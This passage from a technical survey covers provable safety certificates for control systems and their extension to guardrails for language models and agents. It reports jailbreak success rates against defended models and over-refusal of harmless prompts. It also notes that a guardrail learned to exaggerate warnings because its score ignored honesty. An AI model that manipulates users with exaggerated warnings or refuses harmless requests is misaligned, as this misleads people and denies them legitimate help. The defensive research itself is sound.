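For p = 0.99, R must be at least 100 on the failure set. For p = 0.999, it must be at least 1,000.

In a version of the earlier boat example with a calmer river, the waterfall is still at cell 0 and the jetty at cell 5, and the boat starts in cell 3. At each step, its policy moves it one cell upstream with probability 0.9, and a gust pushes it one cell downstream with probability 0.1. A function that grows fivefold with each cell towards the waterfall meets all four conditions for p = 0.99.

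| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 125 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Expected next value of R | – | 17 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.136 | – |

In cell 2, for instance, the expected next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, which is below 5. The smallest drop is in cell 4 and gives ε = 0.064.

The proof follows R along a run, setting it to zero for good once the machine reaches the target and freezing it if it reaches 100 or more. The average over all runs then never rises, so it stays at or below 1. Because R is never negative, the average would exceed 1 if more than 1 per cent of runs reached 100, so at most 1 per cent do. Every failure state has a value of at least 100, so at most 1 per cent of runs fail before they reach the target.

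The other runs eventually arrive. Every step before a run ends lowers the expected value by at least ε. The expected value starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so a run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, which is about 16 steps for the boat.

The bound can be loose. The boat's true chance of reaching the jetty is about 99.86 per cent, while this R certifies 1 − 1/125, or 99.2 per cent. The method also cannot certify p = 1 when there is a failure set, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

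### Checking infinitely many states

The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it involves the average output of a neural network over random next states. Žikelić and colleagues check a stricter condition at the points of a grid and use Lipschitz constants to show that the original condition holds at the states in between.

Suppose a state x is within a distance τ of a grid point. Let L_f, L_π and L_R be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and R. The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π τ, so the next states differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the next values of R by at most L_R times that. The present values differ by at most L_R τ. If the expected value of R falls by more than Kτ at the grid point, where

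K = L_R (L_f (1 + L_π) + 1),

it therefore also falls at x.

Suppose L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_R = 10, so that K = 40. If R falls by 0.1 per step at the grid points, τ must be below 0.0025. A square region two units wide then needs about 640,000 grid points, and a four-dimensional region of the same width needs at least 400 billion.

The verifier bounds the expected value of R at a grid point by dividing the possible disturbances into small ranges and computing an upper limit for R over each. It computes these limits with *interval arithmetic*, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. It uses the same technique to check the conditions on the starting states and the failure set. If a check fails, the learner trains on the points where it failed and the verifier refines the grid.

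All three test systems had only two state variables. Žikelić and colleagues allowed three hours for each attempt and recorded the highest probability the verifier could prove. For comparison, they adapted the certificate from *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), which proves that the system reaches its target but is trained without taking the failure set into account.

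| System | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Adapted older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | no proof |

These figures are proven lower bounds, so the true success rates may be higher.

In a second experiment, the policies had only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The method can therefore repair a policy, but only if the initial policy is reasonable.

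The proof assumes that the equations of motion, their Lipschitz constant and the probability distribution of the disturbances are known. It also assumes that the state never leaves the bounded region where R is defined. The result can fail if the distribution is wrong. If gusts hit the boat with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected next value in cell 3 is 1.16, so R rises on average instead of falling. The boat's true chance of success is then about 98.5 per cent, below the certified 99.

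In later work, the check needs less computation. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) penalises large Lipschitz constants in training, as Žikelić and colleagues also did, so that a coarser grid is enough, and it proves a tighter probability bound. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) works with the logarithm of the certificate. For p = 0.999999, an ordinary certificate has to rise from 1 to a million, which makes it steep, while its logarithm rises only from 0 to about 14. The method also uses tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, and it proved the highest bounds in the paper's tests, up to 0.999999, within ten minutes. Four of the benchmarks have two state variables, and the harder ones have three and four.

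All these proofs treat time as a series of steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time.

### Checking a learned value function

A verifier can also check a learned safety value function, and the function need not solve the safety Bellman equation exactly. Call it W. It is enough that every state with W(x) ≥ 0 satisfies

W(x) ≤ min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of W(f(x,u,w))}.

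The set of states with W ≥ 0 is then controlled invariant and contains no failure states, even if W is far below the true V. A function equal to −1 everywhere passes trivially but certifies no states.

*ConDR* trains its network towards such a function, called a *subsolution*, because errors in the opposite direction make W too high, which labels unsafe states as safe. Training makes the inequality more likely to hold, but proving it still requires a separate check.

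One way to check it is with a neural-network verifier, which takes a box of inputs and computes limits on the output that hold throughout the box. For example, suppose a single unit outputs max{0, 2a − b}, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 1.5, so the output lies between 0 and 1.5. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), the limits are instead linear functions of the input. Over many layers, either kind of limit can become too loose to prove anything, and the verifier then has to split the box into smaller ones.

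Other verifiers avoid this looseness by giving each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive. They then use mixed-integer optimisation to search for a violation, which can be slow because 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) designs its networks for this kind of check. Clement and colleagues run such a check periodically during training, between searches for counterexamples. They first learn the machine's dynamics and safety function from samples, so a successful check proves a property of those learned models and does not cover their errors.

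A Lipschitz constant can also certify a single planned trajectory. If each disturbance shifts the state by at most 0.01 and the dynamics enlarge differences by a factor of at most 1.1 per step, the real machine stays within 0.16 of the simulated one for ten steps. If the ten-step simulation stays more than 0.16 from the failure set and ends more than 0.16 inside the target, the real machine also succeeds. After fifty steps, however, the bound is almost 12, which is too large to be useful.

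In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) offer two checks for learned reach-avoid values when disturbances stay within known bounds. Both can run offline over a whole region or online around the current state. They tested the framework on a racing drone with 12 state variables and on a simulated highway manoeuvre with 10.

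Wang and colleagues describe two further approaches. One computes a region that contains every trajectory the controller could produce from a set of starting states, and proves that this region does not overlap the failure set. The other simulates the learned policy from randomly chosen states where the learned value is at least a threshold δ. If more than 0.1 per cent of these states led to failure, the chance that 13,800 independent simulations would all avoid it would be about one in a million. This calculation does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes sampling attractive for large systems.

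| Check | What must be known | What a successful check covers | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with Lipschitz constants | Equations of motion and Lipschitz constants | Every state in the region | A Lipschitz constant that is too low |
| Neural-network verifier | Equations in a form the verifier can handle | Every state in the chosen boxes | Model errors outside the disturbance bounds |
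| Region containing all trajectories | Equations and disturbance bounds | Every start in the set, usually for a limited time | A disturbance outside the bounds |
| Random simulations | An accurate simulator | All but a small share of starts, for a limited time | Starts in use that differ from the sampled ones |

Random simulations leave a small share of starting states uncovered. Even if only 0.05 per cent of starting states lead to failure, most runs will fail if the machine begins most of them in those states. An engineer who chooses δ after seeing the results needs fresh simulations or a statistical correction.

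It is hard to say which system verified in 2025 or 2026 is the largest, partly because papers count different things. A check around one state of a 12-variable drone proves much less than a check of a whole region. *From Global to Local* (2026) compromises by running 30-step simulations from 468 points around the machine, spaced 10 centimetres apart, with the opponent's current state held fixed. The grid therefore covers two position coordinates instead of the full state space.

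### Planning from pixels with an error bound

Most of the methods described so far need equations of motion or a trusted simulator. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a method that trains a self-predictive model from images and recorded actions, then allows for the model's errors when planning.

The model follows LeWorldModel but compresses each image to between 5 and 48 numbers instead of LeWorldModel's 192. Its state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image, which supplies velocity. Training compares the model's five-step rollouts with what happened. Without safety constraints, the resulting planner succeeded in 83.5 per cent of runs on a task with a two-jointed arm. Training on single steps reduced this to 24.5 per cent, and giving the predictor two past latent states instead of the explicit changes reduced it to 1 per cent.

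Conformal calibration turns past prediction errors into an ellipsoid around each predicted latent state. A planner then uses *system level synthesis*, a method from control theory, to optimise a sequence of actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. Feedback keeps the uncertainty small. For example, if errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and each step adds at most 0.01, the state can be about 0.16 away from the plan after ten steps without feedback. A feedback rule that halves the deviation at every step keeps it within 0.02.

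The states that the machine may reach under this rule form a *tube* around the plan. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state a safety score. The planner requires every state in the tube to score above a threshold and to lie in a region that contains 90 per cent of the calibration data. The machine carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. This approach is called *robust model predictive control*.

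The paper's theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the latent state stays in the tube throughout one planning horizon. The proof allows an error probability of δ/T at each of the T steps, so the total is at most δ. At the rates of the recorded data, the horizon is five steps (0.1 seconds) for the arm and ten steps (0.5 seconds) for the other two constrained tasks. Nath and colleagues set the permitted error at 0.1 for the arm and for moving a cube, and at 0.4 for moving a rope. If these figures apply to the whole horizon, the theorem guarantees only a 60 per cent chance that the rope stays in its tube for half a second.

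This probability does not cover the classifier, which is calibrated separately and has its own error rate. It also does not cover a whole run, because each new plan brings another chance of error. The plan is not required to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe, so it can lead into a doomed state, as SafeDreamer's plans can.

The theorem also depends on assumptions that the experiments may not meet:

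- The prediction errors must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues took these data from the same expert recordings that they used to train the model. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, so the ellipsoids may be too small.
- The tube calculation replaces the neural predictor with a linear approximation around the plan. The theorem has no term for the error of this approximation.
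- The planner must satisfy all its constraints. To save time, the implementation performs only one round of optimisation per step instead of repeating until the solution settles.

The simulation results are nevertheless strong. The arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while it moved the cube, and the rope had to clear a bump. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe and, in brackets, the share that stayed safe and reached the goal. Each task had about 35 runs.

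| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 54% (54%) |
| Latent safety filter | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 37% (37%) |
| Constraints without the tube | 100% (97%) | 31% (28%) | 69% (61%) |
| SLS² | 100% (100%) | 94% (94%) | 100% (89%) |

The third row is the most informative because those runs used the same model, classifier and region of familiar states, and lacked only the tube. The tube's allowance for prediction errors therefore explains most of the gain on the cube and rope tasks. The comparison with the latent safety filter is less certain because Nath and colleagues built their own version of the filter and usually set its intervention threshold to zero, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on their real arm.

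Even after 35 runs without a violation, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. SLS² also took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds to plan each step, far too slow for tasks recorded at 20 to 50 steps a second. In the hardware test, two real robot arms stretched a rope, but the planner ran without tubes or safety constraints.

### Barriers trained with few labels

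In *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, Anand and Kolathaya (2025) train a barrier B and a controller together on latent states from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. B should be at most zero on images labelled safe and above zero on images labelled unsafe, and the controller should never let B rise. If these conditions held everywhere, a machine that started in the safe region could not reach the unsafe one.

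The method needs labels only for images that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. For a pendulum, the safe examples are within 15 degrees of upright and nearly still, and the unsafe ones are more than 90 degrees away or moving fast. The images in between need no labels because the requirement that the barrier B not rise applies to them too. The world model was trained on 50,000 random transitions, and the barrier and controller on about 250 trajectories.

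However, the conditions appear only as penalties on sampled states. A network that outputs zero for every image would incur none of the barrier penalties, yet it would not separate safe from unsafe. The trained barriers did separate most of the examples, and in a second test the controller steered a simulated car around an obstacle. Anand and Kolathaya show these results in plots, without failure rates, and state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also have no formal proof for their 2025 latent barrier, but they tested it in repeated trials on a real robot arm.

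A verifier could in principle check such a barrier over a region of latent space. DINOv2 turns each image into 256 patches of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers in total, which is far too many dimensions to check with a grid. The latent states in *Pixels to Proofs* have between 10 and 144 numbers, including the changes between images. The smallest are close in size to the racing drone's 12-variable state, but a proof would still apply only to the learned predictor unless someone also bounded its error on the real machine.

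## Can the same reasoning guard language models and software agents?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A software agent is a language model whose output also triggers actions, such as clicking a button in an online shop. Most guardrails for such systems classify each request or output and block those that look harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that an output's consequences depend on what the user does next, so nobody can judge them from the output alone. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, which is harmless in itself, but the child takes a metal one and later puts it in the microwave. A safe answer would have specified a microwave-safe bowl.

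### What carries over

| Control problem | Language model or agent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation or task history, the user and the outside world | The history is on record, the rest is hidden |
| Action | A token, a message or a tool call | Natural, but with far more options |
| Dynamics | New text joins the history, then the user and the world respond | Exact for the text, unknown for the responses |
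| Failure set | Harmful outcomes, such as an injury or a financial loss | Hard to define and often hard to observe |
| Target set | The task finished safely | Clear for a purchase, vague for advice |

Adding a token to a known history gives exactly one new history, so the dynamics of the text alone don't have to be learned. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes text generation this way. But there are too many possible texts to use a grid. Llama 3 models choose among 128,256 tokens at each step, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token messages.

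The hidden part of the state causes the same problem as a fiber does for a latent certificate. If the child says they took a bowl, the transcript is the same whether the bowl is metal or glass, so a cautious monitor has to assume metal. Unlike a camera's encoder, a chatbot can ask the child which it is.

### The user as the disturbance

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the user's next action h as reachability analysis treats a disturbance. If z is the AI system's internal state and a its output, their equation is

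V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of min over h in H(z) of E[V(z′)]},

where H(z) contains the user actions that the designer considers possible, and E averages over what the system observes next. Their theorem carries over the filter argument of Hsu and colleagues. With a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback policy can keep the interaction safe, an interaction that starts safe stays safe as long as the user stays within H(z).

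The usefulness of the guarantee depends largely on the choice of H(z). If H(z) contains everything a person could do, few states are safe, because a user might microwave the metal bowl despite a warning. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers exclude reckless behaviour, such as a harmful act by someone who knows its consequences. The guarantee then does not cover a user who does it anyway.

Users also change in response to what the AI system says. The theory allows for this because the full state includes the user's beliefs and intentions, but estimating how they respond is much harder. Someone who has received ten needless warnings may ignore the eleventh, so a set H(z) based on new users could be too small for experienced ones.

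The theorem also covers only failures that the AI system can infer. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may have no way to detect that a remark has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs. They suggest learning these needs from explicit rules, common sense, direct feedback and a person's behaviour over time. For example, the user usually has to tell the system about a severe food allergy. They expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

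### Recovery instead of refusal

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail of this kind, called ReGuard. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to serve as both the monitor and the fallback policy. The model reads a text description of the situation, and a simulator provides the consequences during training, so the method has no separately learned predictor.

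The model's score for each token is its estimate of the safety value after that token. Training uses the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.99, but applies the discount only when a message is complete and the simulated world advances, so a long message is discounted no more than a short one. To keep the text readable, training considers only the most likely tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the original model's probability.

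In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chooses left, right or straight ahead every half second. The researchers trained ReGuard for this task with the discounted reach-avoid equation. Each model in the table steered the car throughout.

| Model that steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
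| Language model trained to copy that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The second and fourth rows show the same training method with different feedback. Judging one answer at a time works when the judge already knows the long-term consequences, but works badly when the judge is a language model that has to guess them. The fourth row's method follows earlier work such as *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), which, according to Pandya and colleagues, scores single pieces of text. The GPT results are weak evidence about newer models or about GPT-5 with more time to reason.

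ReGuard's monitor is weaker than its F1 score of 0.99 for recognising safe states suggests. It rejected only 56 per cent of the actions that led to situations from which ReGuard's own fallback policy could not recover, because it overestimated what that policy could do.

The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter around three other language models and compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. The classifier predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure, and stopped when it predicted one. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, whereas a real moving car cannot stop instantly. ReGuard had the highest rate of safe arrivals with all three models. Giving the classifier a recovery policy hardly helped because, like the one-step monitor in the example of the car and the wall, it detected danger too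 late.

The second task was a simulated shop in which the agent had to bring a cart below a 50-dollar budget before checkout, with at most five removals. This task has doomed states too. For example, a cart of eight 12-dollar items costs 96 dollars. With four removals left, the agent can get down to 48 dollars, but with three left it can only reach 60, so it will overspend even though it has not yet bought anything. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. ReGuard's base model succeeded with five, so the improvement was two carts.

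In the third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When it advised only if the driver's intended action seemed unsafe, safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who heeded only urgent advice, they rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write in capitals. The prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so the task tested only the wording of the advice. Both drivers also had fixed personalities, so the task didn't test how a person would respond after growing tired of urgent warnings. The margin function measures collisions but not honesty, so an exaggerated warning that works scores as well as a true one. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse such methods to manipulate users.

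### Barriers on a model's activations

Other methods intervene inside the language model. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as vectors of numbers, called *activations*, which can play the part of the latent state. Chen and colleagues learn a safe region of activations with flat faces, a *polytope*. Their method, SaP, converts the activations x into features f(x) and treats them as safe if

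φₖ · f(x) ≤ ξₖ for every face k,

where training sets the directions φₖ and thresholds ξₖ from text labelled safe or unsafe. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on the same definition. If the activations violate a constraint, SaP searches for the smallest change that satisfies all of them, and the model continues from there. Its weights stay the same.

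SaP reduced the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent for Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent for Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. But Chen and colleagues observed that the models, especially Ministral-8B, answered many of these prompts incoherently, which may be harmless but is hardly a recovery. They also found that an ordinary neural classifier recognised unsafe text more accurately than SaP on all three models but worked less well for steering.

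Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the flat faces with neural networks b₁ to b_K, which can represent curved boundaries. They combine these into one barrier,

B(x) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb_K(x))).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so B never exceeds the smallest bₖ. If B is zero or more, every constraint therefore holds. Let v be the change in activations that the model would make from one token to the next. The filter chooses the nearest change u that satisfies ∇B · u + αB ≥ 0, which is

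u = v + max{0, −(∇B · v + αB)} ∇B/‖∇B‖².

The filter leaves v unchanged if it is acceptable. Otherwise, it moves v just far enough to make it acceptable, in the direction in which B increases fastest. Applying this formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP's search.

The table shows the share of hostile prompts that got a harmful answer. The tailored prompts were optimised against the defended model and did not appear in training.

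| Model | Standard prompts: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Tailored prompts: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

SaP's results differ from those in its own paper because Tran and colleagues retrained it on different data. BarrierSteer's success against the tailored prompts, which are the harder test, ranges from nearly complete to slight. Qwen2-1.5B's score on an arithmetic test fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' other abilities as intact. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut Qwen2-1.5B's failures on tailored prompts to 2.7 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless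 test prompts, up from 29 per cent.

Barriers for different harms can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained a barrier for each of 14 risk categories on Qwen2-1.5B. A single barrier reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8 to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

The theorem behind BarrierSteer assumes that the filter can push the activations in any direction. Under that assumption, there is no state from which harm is unavoidable, so the filter corrects the present activations without computing which futures remain possible. However, because the labels mark every token in a harmful answer as unsafe, including the first, the barrier can learn how harmful answers tend to begin. It can then forecast what the existing model will do, like the progress monitor of Crosby and colleagues. A reachability value function would instead estimate whether any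 continuation can still avoid harm.

A barrier condition also allows the activations to come arbitrarily close to the boundary. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that grows without limit as the distance between a toxicity score and its threshold shrinks to ε. They prove that the distance stays above ε from suitable starting states. If the filter uses a smooth approximation of the toxicity classifier with an error of at most η, the true distance is still at least ε − η, or 0.07 for ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03. But their model treats the network's layers as continuous time and leaves out the random choice of tokens, and they state that the guarantees do not cover a deployed language model.

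### Harms outside the labels

Filters trained on labelled text can miss the metal bowl, because advice to take a bowl contains nothing toxic. ReGuard learns from outcomes instead, but only from those its simulator measures. In the shopping task, a cart below 50 dollars counts as a success even if the agent has removed the one item the user needed. A target set that required the needed items would correct this, but the designer would have to know what they were. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many domains lack simulators with reliable outcome signals. Their guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, while users may need different ones.

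### When stopping is not safe

Guardrails for software agents often treat stopping as an invariant target, like the parked car, but stopping is safe only if no harm follows while the agent does nothing. The shopping task violates this condition because checkout happens after a fixed number of steps, so an agent that stops with an overfull cart still overspends.

An irreversible action can be safe. Suppose an agent copies a company's records to a new server and then deletes the originals. The deletion does no harm if the agent has first checked that the copies are intact. If it has not checked and the copies are damaged, no fallback policy can recover the records. The filter therefore has to reject the deletion until the agent has checked the copies, and it can do so only if its state includes whether the agent has done this.

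Designers can make this easier by letting the agent wait safely before each irreversible step, for example with a draft order that expires unless the user confirms it. Pandya and colleagues' shop tests whether an agent can prevent a bad purchase, but not whether it can reverse one by returning the goods. Bad advice can be harder to undo than a purchase, because the user may act on it before a correction arrives.
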